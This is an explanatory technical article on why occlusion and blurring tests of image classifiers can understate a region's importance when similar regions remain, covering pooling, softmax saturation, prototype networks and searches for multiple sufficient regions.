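# Why removing a salient image region often leaves a classifier's prediction unchanged when similar regions remain

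## What does an occlusion or blurring test measure?

An occlusion test is a way to find out which parts of an image a classifier relies on. The tester covers one region, runs the classifier again and compares the new output with the old. A blurring test works the same way but blurs the region instead of covering it. Both are forms of ablation, which means removing part of an input (or part of a model's internal representation) to see what changes. The tester only needs to give the classifier images and read its scores, without access to its internals. The Alan Turing Institute's *Occlusion Sensitivity*, a reference page on the technique, lists practical uses such as covering parts of a chest X-ray to learn which areas a pneumonia detector depends on, or checking that a crop-disease classifier responds to lesions on the plant and ignores the soil around it.

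The same procedure can also check the saliency maps that many other explanation methods produce. A saliency map scores each part of an image by its supposed importance to the prediction. If the map is right, removing the regions it highlights should weaken the prediction.

Suppose a classifier has to label a side-on photograph of a passenger airliner as an airliner, a freighter or a business jet. The plane has forty near-identical windows along its fuselage. Freighters mostly lack cabin windows and business jets have only a few, so a long row of windows is good evidence for an airliner, and suppose the classifier has learned to use it. The photograph and its numbers are invented, but real classifiers do make distinctions this fine. The network in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts aircraft photographs into 70 families, some of which differ only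 in subtle structural details.

### From pixels to a prediction

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three colour values per pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through eight layers. In the first layer, small learned filters slide over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid recording how strongly the filter's pattern matches at each position. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's maps, with pooling steps in between that keep the strongest match in each neighbourhood. Zeiler and Fergus found that the patterns grow more complex in later layers, from corners and edges in the second to dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth.

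The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of a class = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Suppose the airliner photograph has logits of 6 for airliner, 3 for freighter and 1 for business jet. The exponentials are about 403, 20 and 3, so the probability of "airliner" is 403/426, or about 0.95. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change any probability, so only the differences between them matter.

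A saliency map for this prediction might be bright along the row of windows and dark in the sky. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, write that such maps aim to identify which regions of an image the classifier uses to produce its output. The bright row is therefore a claim that the classifier's airliner score depends on those pixels, not that a person would look there. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A correct map for that classifier has to highlight the road, but anyone who grades the map against a box drawn around the car will mark it down for doing so.

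A saliency map that agrees with the model is usually called faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines faithfulness strictly, as identifying all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Nobody has a list of those regions to compare a map with, so most faithfulness tests rely on removing parts of the image instead.

### Removing one region

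Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network was locating the object in a picture or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label for each position of the square. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, most positions did not change the top label. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top label became "tennis ball".

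The single-removal test in use today has the same steps.

1. Run the classifier on the intact image x and record f(x), its score for the predicted class.
2. Choose a region p. It may be a patch (one cell of a grid laid over the image), a square at one stop of a sliding window, or the area that a saliency map highlights.
3. Replace the pixels in p and leave all the others alone.
4. Run the same classifier, with the same weights, on the altered image.
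5. Subtract the new score from the old one.

In symbols, following Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods:

drop(p) = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

Step 3 requires choosing what to put in the region's place, because a classifier expects a full grid of numbers. Fong and Vedaldi describe three replacements: a constant colour, such as the average; random noise, drawn separately for each pixel; and a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The choice can change the result, and blur in particular leaves coarse traces of the original content.

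A positive drop means the region supported the class. The drop can also be negative. When Fong and Vedaldi perturbed a box over the back bumper of a truck, the probability of the truck class rose from 0.717 to 0.850. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced a widely used saliency method of the same name, interprets such rises as possible signs of other, confusing classes in the covered area. The result also depends on the size of the cover. *Grad-CAM* tested squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a fair compromise between sharp and smooth maps. A small square can miss a feature, as the Alan Turing Institute warns, and a large one can hide several relevant regions at once.

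The formula always compares the full image with the full image minus one region. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places it in a family of 26 explanation methods that all remove parts of the input, most of which test many more combinations. Some add a single part to an empty input. Others, such as those based on the Shapley value from game theory, average a part's effect over all possible sets of the other parts. Single removal is appealing largely because it requires little computation. On a 14 by 14 grid of patches, it takes 196 altered images, one for each patch, whereas there are 2 to the power of 196 possible combinations of patches. However, it measures each patch's effect only when all the other patches are present.

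### Four measures of the change

Depending on the study, the score f is a logit, a probability or some other function of the output. Suppose the tester covers the airliner's tail fin with grey, and the logits change from 6, 3 and 1 to 4.5, 3.5 and 1.

| Quantity | Intact image | Tail fin covered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner logit | 6.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Margin over the highest rival | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
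| Airliner probability | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Predicted class | airliner | airliner | no flip |

The logit drop is the fall in the class's raw score, regardless of changes in the other classes. The margin is that logit minus the highest rival logit, so the margin drop also includes the half point that "freighter" gained. With only two classes, the margin equals the log-odds of the probability. The probability drop is the easiest of the three to read, but it is the hardest to compare between images because a very confident classifier's logit can fall substantially before its probability changes noticeably.

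The flip rate is the share of images in a set whose predicted class changes after the ablation. If 12 images out of 200 change class, the flip rate is 6%. An image flips when its margin falls below zero, so the airliner photograph would flip only if its margin dropped by more than 3. Removing the tail fin lowered the margin by 2, two thirds of the way to zero, but a flip rate would count the photograph as unchanged.

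An occlusion test can also measure changes inside the network, which are distinct from changes in its output. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the total activity of one feature map in the top convolutional layer, the one that responded most strongly to the intact image. In a photograph of a car, this feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. The region that activates the strongest feature can therefore differ from the region whose removal lowers the class probability most.

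### Deletion and insertion curves

A saliency map ranks every pixel, and a single removal checks only one part of that ranking. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that test the whole ranking. For the deletion score, the tester sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, runs the classifier, records the probability of the class, and repeats with the next batch until the image is blank. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A good map should rank the decisive pixels first, so the probability should fall quickly and the area should be small. For the insertion score, the tester starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good map should make the probability rise quickly and the area large.

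Here are invented figures for the airliner, with five steps of 20% each. To keep the arithmetic simple, insertion starts from a blank image.

| Share removed or restored | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, in the map's order | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Deletion, in random order | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Insertion, in the map's order | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

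The trapezoidal rule gives the area by multiplying each step's width, 0.2, by the average of the probabilities at its two ends, then adding the results. The first deletion step adds 0.2 × (0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 0.155, and the remaining four add 0.090, 0.045, 0.020 and 0.007, for a total of 0.317. The area is 0.617 for random deletion and 0.725 for insertion, so on these numbers the map does much better than chance.

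Real gaps between methods tend to be narrower. Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on the ResNet50 network, using ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs. Their own method, RISE, which averages over thousands of random masks, scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. A sliding window, which repeats the single-removal test across the image, scored 0.142 and 0.662. The sliding window came last of the four on both measures, both on this network and on a second one.

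Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Poolpol and colleagues, who tested maps for a breast MRI classifier, perturbed 5% of the image at a time and also reported the area under the curve for the first 30% alone, to emphasize the regions a map ranks highest. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first and stops at 90%, so a larger area under its deletion curve is better. Removals in a deletion curve are also cumulative, so 60% of the picture is missing by the third step of the airliner example.

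### What people infer from a drop

Covert and colleagues trace the logic of occlusion and blurring tests to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two situations are alike in every respect but one and their outcomes differ, that one difference is the cause or part of it. Psychologists call the everyday version of this reasoning a subtractive counterfactual, as when someone asks whether an accident would have happened without the rain.

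A large drop in the classifier's score after region p is occluded or blurred means that p was important to the prediction, unless the grey square or blur itself misled the classifier. The original and altered images differ only inside p, so the change in score must come from there.

A drop near zero establishes only that a region adds little to the rest of the image, but people also commonly take a small drop to mean that the region is unimportant. Petsiuk and colleagues base the deletion score on the intuition that removing the cause "will force the base model to change its decision", which suggests that if the decision doesn't change, the cause must lie elsewhere. Poolpol and colleagues, explaining why a plausible heat map can mislead a clinician, mention the case where the map highlights a lesion but perturbing the lesion has little effect on the prediction. In many such cases it will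 be right to suspect that the region is unimportant. But concluding that the classifier didn't use the region requires assuming that nothing left in the image can provide the same evidence. In Fong and Vedaldi's example, a robin detector should keep predicting "robin" unless the deletion removes the robin. The assumption holds there, though unstated, because the picture they have in mind contains only one robin.

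The airliner has forty windows. Suppose the saliency map is bright along the whole row, and the tester blurs the twelfth window from the front. The airliner logit falls from 6.0 to 5.9 and the other two do not change. The margin falls from 3.0 to 2.9 and the probability from 0.95 to 0.94, so the prediction is still "airliner". The change could be this small because thirty-nine similar windows remain. According to *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a study of classifiers for very large images, removing one redundant copy of a target can leave the score almost unchanged with any removal-based method. The change would also be this small if the classifier had ignored the twelfth window, so the result does not justify the usual reading that the map was wrong about that window.

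## Why does the score barely move when a similar region remains?

Blurring one of the airliner's forty windows lowered the airliner logit by only 0.1. Several aspects of how a classifier combines evidence from different parts of an image could explain such a small drop. Some classifiers keep only the best match, and others take an average. Nearly all then turn the result into a decision that surplus evidence cannot change.

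In a slightly larger version of the example, a 7 by 7 grid covers the photograph, and the row of windows crosses four of the 49 cells, with ten windows in each. A feature that responds to rows of windows matches these four cells with strengths of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7. It matches each of the other 45 cells, which contain sky, tarmac and the rest of the plane, with a strength of 0.5. We assume for now that covering a cell lowers its match to 0.5 and doesn't affect the other cells.

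### Local and image-level scores

Each of the 49 numbers is a local feature score, which describes the match at one position. Usually, a pooling step combines all 49 into one image-level feature score, and the layer that computes the logits receives only that score for each feature. Covering a cell can therefore cut a local score by nine tenths but barely change the image-level score.

Prototype networks make both kinds of score easy to see. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first widely used prototype network, which identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes. A prototype is a patch from a training photograph, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and the network has ten for each of 200 species.

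1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each cell.
2. For each prototype, which is a vector of the same length, the network computes the squared distance d² to the vector in every cell.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. These are the local scores.
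4. It keeps the largest of the 49 similarities. This is global maximum pooling, and the result is the image-level score.
5. It multiplies the image-level scores by learned weights and adds them up to get the logits, which go through softmax.

The similarity score grows quickly as the distance approaches zero. If we ignore ε, a score of 5.0 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.007, and a score of 0.5 to about 1.54. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against the head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

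Later prototype networks differ from earlier ones more in how they measure similarity than in how they pool it. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) compares designs that measure similarity by angle or by Gaussian density, and nearly all of them still keep only the maximum similarity.

### Maximum pooling and the runner-up

Under maximum pooling, the intact photograph's image-level score for windows is 5.0, the highest of its 49 local scores. Covering the cell with that score lowers its local score to 0.5, but another cell still scores 4.9, so the image-level score drops by only 0.1. Covering any one of the other three window cells leaves the image-level score unchanged, because 5.0 is still the maximum. Covering all four leaves only background, and the image-level score drops by 4.5, which is 45 times the sum of the single drops.

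Removing a single region here measures the gap between the best match and the second best. Matches of 50.0 and 49.9 would produce the same drop of 0.1 as matches of 0.6 and 0.5.

Cumulative removal has the same problem. If the tester covers the cells one after another, best first, the score goes from 5.0 to 4.9, 4.8, 4.7 and finally 0.5, so the last cell appears to account for 4.2 of the total drop of 4.5. In the reverse order, the score stays at 5.0 for the first three removals and falls by the full 4.5 on the fourth. Either way, nearly all of the drop is attributed to whichever cell is covered last. A deletion curve for this feature would stay almost flat until the last group of windows was removed, even if the saliency map had correctly ranked the windows first.

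Chen and colleagues describe the pooled score as how strongly a part is present in *some* patch of the image. A second copy does not make the part more present in that sense, so the small change in score is not a defect in the classifier.

The small change then passes to the logits. ProtoPNet starts training with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. With those weights, covering the best cell lowers the airliner logit by 0.1 and raises each rival logit by 0.05. The airliner's margin would fall from 3.0 to 2.85, and the photograph would keep its label. Covering all four cells would reduce the margin by 6.75, to −3.75, and the photograph would lose its label.

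The same effect occurs on a smaller scale in the intermediate pooling layers of ordinary convolutional networks, where the second-highest activation can replace the highest only if it is nearby. With global pooling, it can be anywhere in the image.

### Checking the score at its original position

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues designed a deletion test that avoids interference from the second-most similar region. They studied the heat maps that ProtoPNet and a related network, ProtoTree, produce to show which part of a photograph resembled a prototype. ProtoTree feeds its image-level scores into a decision tree. To draw a heat map, it keeps only the position with the highest similarity and sets the others to zero, so a user can't see when another position scored almost as high.

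The test records the highest similarity to the prototype and the position where it occurs. It then masks the pixels that the heat map ranks highest, in steps of 0.1% of the image, up to 2%. After each step, it recomputes the score at the *same* position, even if another position now scores higher, and divides it by the original score. A ratio near 0 indicates that the heat map ranked the pixels behind the match highly, while a ratio near 1 indicates that it did not.

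In the four-region example, whether a heat map passes the test depends on where the score is measured. Suppose the map correctly marks the best cell and the tester masks it. At the original position, the ratio is 0.5/5.0, or 0.10, and the map passes. With the image-level score, the ratio is 4.9/5.0, or 0.98, and the map fails even though it is correct.

The test did expose some poor maps. A shorter version of the paper, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), adds random maps as a baseline. On test photographs of birds, ProtoTree's own heat maps averaged a ratio of 0.95, barely better than the 0.98 for random maps. A method that traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels reached 0.65. The next most similar region could not have kept these ratios high, so they are good evidence that ProtoTree's standard maps mark the wrong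 pixels.

The ratio shows where one local score came from, but not whether the final decision depends on that position. In the example, a map passes with a ratio of 0.10 for a cell whose removal lowers the airliner's margin by only 0.15. To test whether the class depends on that position, the tester has to run the pooling and later layers on the altered image, where the runner-up can again contribute to the score.

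### When the local score survives too

The calculations so far assume that covering a cell reduces its score to background level. In real networks, a local score also depends on pixels outside its cell, and Xu-Darme and colleagues warn that it may depend on the entire image. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, blurring the patch where a feature was most active lowered the feature's activation there by 0.310 on average, while blurring the 3 by 3 block of patches around it lowered the activation by 1.578, about five times as much.

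The mixing goes further in vision transformers. These networks split an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between all of them, however far apart. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, examined five transformer classifiers that explain their predictions through parts or prototypes. On 200 bird photographs, they replaced the pixels of each explained part with the average colour, a blurred copy or noise, and measured how much of the evidence credited to that part remained. Depending on the classifier and the replacement, 62% to 108% did. (A figure above 100% means that the credited evidence grew after the part's own pixels had gone.)

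A second-best match could contribute to some of these figures, since several of the five look for the best match. But Tomczyk and colleagues tested two versions of their own classifier, which assigns its evidence to fixed parts such as a head or a wing. After they replaced a part with the average colour, 86% of its evidence remained with full attention, compared with 5.9% when the network processed every part in isolation. This suggests that attention is the main cause.

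So for a transformer, checking the score at its original position may not be enough. The ratio can stay near 1 even when the map marked the right part, because the score at that position partly depended on the rest of the bird. One way to test for this is to change everything in the image except the part. *ProtoQuant* (2026), a paper on another prototype network, uses a benchmark that does this and measures how far the highlighted box moves and how much the prototype's similarity falls.

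### Average pooling

Many classifiers average their local scores. For example, the last feature layer of the aircraft classifier from the sparse autoencoder study is a 7 by 7 grid, and the network averages each channel over the 49 cells before computing the logits.

In the four-region example, the 49 matches add up to 41.9, so the average is 0.855. Covering the best cell lowers the sum by 4.5 and the average by 4.5/49, or 0.092. Covering the other three cells one at a time lowers the average by 4.4/49, 4.3/49 and 4.2/49. Covering all four together lowers it by 17.4/49, or 0.355, which is exactly the sum of the four single drops. With average pooling, a tester could therefore find the joint effect by adding up the single ones.

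The single drops are still small, but redundancy isn't the reason, because covering a cell of windows would cause the same drop of 4.5/49, or about 0.092, if no other cell contained windows. That drop is everything the feature contributed above background when only one cell contains windows, but about a quarter of it when four do. A tester who sees only the 0.092 cannot tell these cases apart.

The aircraft study made this comparison directly, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks down each cell's activations into a small number of active features. Eight features were switched off one at a time. Switching a feature off only in its most active cell lowered the logit of the correct class by 0.007 on average. Switching it off in all 49 cells lowered the logit by 0.098, fourteen times as much. For one of the eight features, which responded mainly to windows on commercial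 airliners, the drops were 0.014 and 0.074. None of these interventions changed a prediction, perhaps because other internal features carried related evidence.

The cell scores add exactly only in the pooling step. Earlier layers can make one cell's score depend on another cell's pixels, and the steps after the average can be nonlinear.

### Top-k pooling and focal similarity

Top-k pooling is a compromise between taking the maximum and taking the average, because it averages only the k highest local scores. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (Amorim, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a version of ProtoPNet that detects cancer in images of lymph node tissue, averaging the top 5% of patches for each prototype. *FARE* (2026) describes a system for catching providers who secretly swap one image generator for another. The system divides each image into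 an 8 by 8 grid and averages the ten highest anomaly scores.

When the tester covers the best cell, the cell ranked k + 1 moves up into the average. The image-level score drops by the difference between the two cells' scores, divided by k. If there are more than k similar regions, the replacement is another good match and the drop is small. If there are k or fewer, the replacement is background, so the drop is larger. The table gives the results for the four-region example, including those for another method, focal similarity.

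| Pooling | Intact score | Drop, best cell covered | Sum of the four single drops | Drop, all four covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 5.000 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 4.500 |
| Top 2 | 4.950 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 4.450 |
| Top 4 | 4.850 | 1.125 | 4.350 | 4.350 |
| Top 10 | 2.240 | 0.450 | 1.740 | 1.740 |
| Average of all 49 | 0.855 | 0.092 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Focal similarity | 4.145 | 0.008 | −0.255 | 4.145 |

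Removing a single region has the largest effect when k equals the number of similar regions, here four. A designer can't ensure that match for every image, because k is usually fixed (or a fixed share of the grid) and the number of similar regions varies. With top-4 pooling, removing one of the four window cells would clearly change the score, but in a photograph with six such cells, removing one would barely change it, much as with max pooling.

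Focal similarity comes from ProtoPool, a prototype network by Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*. They worried that under maximum pooling a prototype can score highly even if every part of the image resembles it, which allows prototypes to settle on backgrounds. ProtoPool therefore subtracts the average local score from the maximum:

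focal score = highest local score − average of all local scores

A prototype that matches a single cell at 5.0, with 0.5 everywhere else, gets a focal score of 4.41. One that matches twenty cells of sky at 5.0 gets only 2.66.

Covering the best cell of windows lowers the maximum by 0.1 and the average by 0.092. These changes almost cancel, so the focal score drops by only 0.008, about a twelfth of the drop under plain maximum pooling. Covering the second-best cell lowers the average but leaves the maximum unchanged, so the score rises by 0.090. A tester who took that rise at face value would conclude that those windows were evidence against the feature.

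Focal similarity could still make redundancy less common in practice, because it rewards prototypes that match only a narrow area. In one of Rymarczyk and colleagues' examples, the highest local score was 6.10 and the average was 0.52. People who rated the salience of the highlighted features from 1 to 5 gave an average of 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 without it. Accuracy on the bird dataset hardly changed, at 85.5% against 85.3%. But these results don't establish how often another region scores almost as high as the top one. Where one does, removing only the top region is less informative than it would be without focal similarity.

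### Softmax and the decision threshold

Even if each region contributes separately to the logits, the prediction can barely change when one is removed. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, airliner and freighter, and for one photograph the airliner logit exceeds the freighter logit by a margin of 3.5. Four regions each contribute 1 to that margin. Without all four, it would be −0.5, slightly in favour of the freighter. The probability of "airliner" is 1/(1 + exp(−margin)).

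| Regions removed | Margin | Airliner probability | Drop from the previous row | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0.971 | – | airliner |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.047 | airliner |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.107 | airliner |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.195 | airliner |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.245 | freighter |

The four regions are interchangeable, so removing any one of them first lowers the probability by 0.047. Removing the last one left lowers it by 0.245, about five times as much. The class changes only at the fourth removal, because any one region is enough to keep the margin above zero. A flip rate based on single removals would therefore show no effect for any of the four regions.

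The score barely moves because the softmax curve is nearly flat when the classifier is confident. The curve is steepest when the two classes are equally likely. A small change in the margin changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor is 0.03 at a probability of 0.971 and 0.25 at 0.5.

In the aircraft study, one feature responded mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737. Blurring the patch where this feature was strongest lowered the margin by 1.395 on average, but it lowered the probability of the correct class by only 0.002 and changed no predictions. Blurring the 3 by 3 block around the patch lowered the margin by 5.693, but changed the prediction in only 4% of the images.

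Unlike the runner-up problem, this one is easy to fix partially by recording the margin. In the table, the margin falls by exactly 1 at every step, so single removal measures each region correctly. Under maximum pooling, however, the margin itself hardly changes, and choosing a different output measure doesn't help. Even joint removal may not visibly change the probability. If the margin had started at 10.5, removing all four regions would have lowered it to 6.5 and the probability from 0.99997 to 0.9985.

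The two effects can also combine. Suppose the prototype network has its starting weights, the same two classes and a margin of 3.5. Covering the best cell of windows lowers the local score under that cell by 90%, but it lowers the margin by only 0.15 and the probability from 0.971 to 0.966.

### Saturation

Similar flattening can happen inside the network, before there are any logits to measure. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a tiny network that has two inputs, a and b, and whose output rises with their sum until it reaches a ceiling of 1:

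output = min(1, a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. Setting either a or b to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the output is still 1. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that perturbation tests may therefore underestimate the importance of features whose contribution has saturated.

With more inputs, the surplus above the ceiling determines how much a tester can remove without changing the output. If each of the airliner's forty windows contributed 0.1 to such a unit, the sum would be 4.0. The tester could blur any thirty of them and the output would stay at 1.0. Blurring a thirty-first would lower it to 0.9. Recording the margin wouldn't reveal the first thirty removals, because the unit caps the sum before it can affect the logits.

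Prototype networks can saturate as well. ProtoTree's similarity is exp(−d²), which never exceeds 1, and cells at squared distances of 0.01 and 0.02 score 0.990 and 0.980. PIP-Net, one of the designs Soria and colleagues compare, turns each cell's similarities to all the prototypes into shares that add up to 1. Several cells can then score just under 1 for the same prototype, and since PIP-Net also keeps only the maximum, removing the highest-scoring cell barely lowers the score.

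For some units, the single drops add up to more than the joint drop. The output min(a, b), for example, is high only when both inputs are high. If both are 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the two single drops add up to 2, twice the effect of removing both. Single drops can therefore add up to more or less than the joint drop, and you can't tell from them alone which kind of unit produced them.

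DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues propose, compares the whole input with a reference, such as all zeros, and divides the total change in the output among the inputs. For min(1, a + b) with both inputs at 1, its basic rule gives each input 0.5, which is also its Shapley value. Gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input, do no better here than single removal, because a small change in a or b has no effect when a + b is above 1. The gradient is therefore zero for both. A gradient-based saliency map could thus show both regions as unimportant, and occluding either one would seem to confirm it.

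## How often does one image contain several regions that are each enough?

The airliner example was designed to have a long row of matching windows, so it doesn't show how often removing a single region misleads on real photographs. That depends on how many photographs contain more evidence than the classifier needs. Several research groups have tried to measure this by searching for sufficient regions, which are regions that preserve the classifier's original prediction when everything else in the image is masked. If a photograph has two sufficient regions that don't overlap, covering one leaves the other fully visible.

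*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes how a group at Oregon State University came across the problem while developing I-GOS, which produces a saliency map by looking for a small mask that lowers the class probability as much as possible. When the group checked the maps with deletion and insertion curves, they found that in some photographs a small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch from the full photograph did not lower the network's confidence. In one photograph of a school bus, the highlighted part and the rest of the picture each gave a high probability on their own. The group suspected that the network had several ways to reach the same answer and that a single map could show only one of them.

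### Searching a 7 by 7 grid

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, followed up with a systematic search. They used VGG, a convolutional network from 2014, and photographs from ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and looked for sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the original probability with the rest masked:

f(only the set visible) ≥ 0.9 × f(full image)

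The airliner had a probability of 0.95, so a set would have to reach 0.855. A set also had to be minimal, meaning no smaller set inside it passed the same test. Otherwise the same region would be counted again with an unnecessary patch of sky attached.

There are 2^49 possible sets, or about 560 trillion, so the group used a beam search, which follows only the most promising ones.

1. Rank the 49 patches with a saliency map, and start with the w highest-ranked patches as w separate sets.
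2. Extend each set by one patch, trying each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the classifier on every extended set and keep the w sets with the highest probability.
4. Repeat until the sets reach the 90% threshold.

The group tried beam widths w from 3 to 15. For about 80% of the photographs, the search found a sufficient set of ten patches (a fifth of the image) or fewer. When the group instead chose ten patches with Grad-CAM or I-GOS, they were sufficient for only about 50% of the photographs.

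A diagram called a structured attention graph displays the results. Its top row shows a few sufficient regions. The next row shows copies of each region with one patch deleted, the row after that shows copies with two patches deleted, and so on. Each copy is labeled with its new probability, and a branch stops when that probability falls below 40%.

The group then showed 60 students pairs of partly covered photographs and asked which photograph in each pair the classifier would score higher. Students who had a structured attention graph answered an average of 8.6 out of ten questions correctly. Those with a Grad-CAM map averaged 5.3 and those with an I-GOS map 5.4, hardly better than guessing. Li notes that the study focused on photographs with several sufficient regions, so the results show that ordinary saliency maps gave people almost no help in predicting the effect of covering a region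 in such photographs.

### One region or two?

Shitole and colleagues found only one sufficient region in most photographs. The average was about two non-overlapping regions per photograph (1.87 with the widest beam), which overstates the number in a typical photograph.

| Search | 1 region | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of the ten highest-ranked patches | 87% | 9% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
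| Beam search, width 3 | 84% | 11% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 15 | 79% | 15% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

A few photographs with many regions cannot explain the whole gap. The percentages in the last row give an average of about 1.2. To raise it to 1.87, the 3% of photographs missing from the row would need more than 20 regions each, and the group's reported variance of 1.01 is far too small for that. The group also reports two as the most common number of regions, which is impossible if 79% of photographs had one. Either one set of figures contains an error or the two sets measure different things.

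The percentages are probably more reliable. Li later wrote that about 30% of images have more than one sufficient region if two regions may share a patch, which is consistent with the 31% total of the corresponding percentages for the widest beam. Another group ran the same search on a version of VGG and found only one sufficient region in 83% of photographs.

Widening the beam from 3 to 15 lowered the share of photographs with only one sufficient region from 84% to 79%. The 79% is probably still too high, because a search can only undercount these regions. All the starting patches come from the top of one saliency map, so the beam can miss a second region in a part of the image that the map ranks low. An even wider beam might lower the share further.

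### MultEX and its searchlight

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) introduced MultEX, a tool that searches without a fixed grid. The figures here come from the paper's 2025 version.

MultEX first builds a responsibility map, which gives each pixel a responsibility of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of pixels that includes it and changes the prediction only when every member is masked. A pixel that can change the prediction alone has a responsibility of 1. If we treat each of the airliner's four groups of windows as one unit, and the class changes only when all four are covered, each group has a responsibility of 1/4. Removing one group at a time would give each a score near zero.

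Calculating exact responsibilities would take far too long, so MultEX estimates them. It cuts the image into a few random parts and checks which combinations of parts keep the class when the rest of the image is masked. Parts that often appear in these combinations get more responsibility, and MultEX cuts them into smaller parts and repeats the test. It runs the whole process from different random cuts, 20 times in the reported experiments, and combines the results.

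The second stage places a "searchlight", a circle of visible pixels on an otherwise masked image, at a random position on this map. If the classifier doesn't return the original class, MultEX widens the circle a few times. If that fails too, it shrinks the circle back and moves it towards pixels with higher average responsibility. Once the classifier returns the original class, MultEX discards surplus pixels by masking the circle again and restoring its pixels in order of responsibility until the class comes back. Many searchlights from different starting points settle on different peaks of the map. Finally, MultEX looks for the largest set of these regions that don't overlap.

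Chockler and colleagues ran MultEX on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. In both settings they used, a region had to produce the original top class. One setting also required it to keep at least 90% of the original probability. The last column of the table gives their results for the grid search with its usual 90% threshold.

| Non-overlapping regions found | MultEX, 90% of original probability | MultEX, any probability | Grid search, 90% |
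|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,052 | 333 | 2,757 |
| 2 | 1,216 | 688 | 733 |
| 3 | 489 | 1,048 | 246 |
| 4 | 135 | 974 | 103 |
| 5 | 30 | 571 | 42 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 309 | 42 |
| Share with two or more | 48% | 92% | 30% |

The regions that MultEX found covered about 8% of the image on average, compared with about 14% for the grid search. Smaller regions leave more room for others, which is probably part of why MultEX found more of them here.

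### How the threshold changes the count

The share of photographs with at least two sufficient regions rises from 48% to 92% when the 90% requirement is dropped. Suppose a tester masks everything in the airliner photograph except two groups of windows, and the logits for airliner, freighter and business jet are 3, 2 and 1. "Airliner" is still the top class, but its probability is only 0.67. This is well below the 0.855 needed to meet the 90% requirement, so the region counts as sufficient only when that requirement is dropped.

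The effect is even larger for some other networks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer. These are the shares of ImageNet photographs in which MultEX found two or more regions:

| Network | 90% of original probability | Any probability |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 13% | 98% |
| ViT-B/32 | 5% | 31% |

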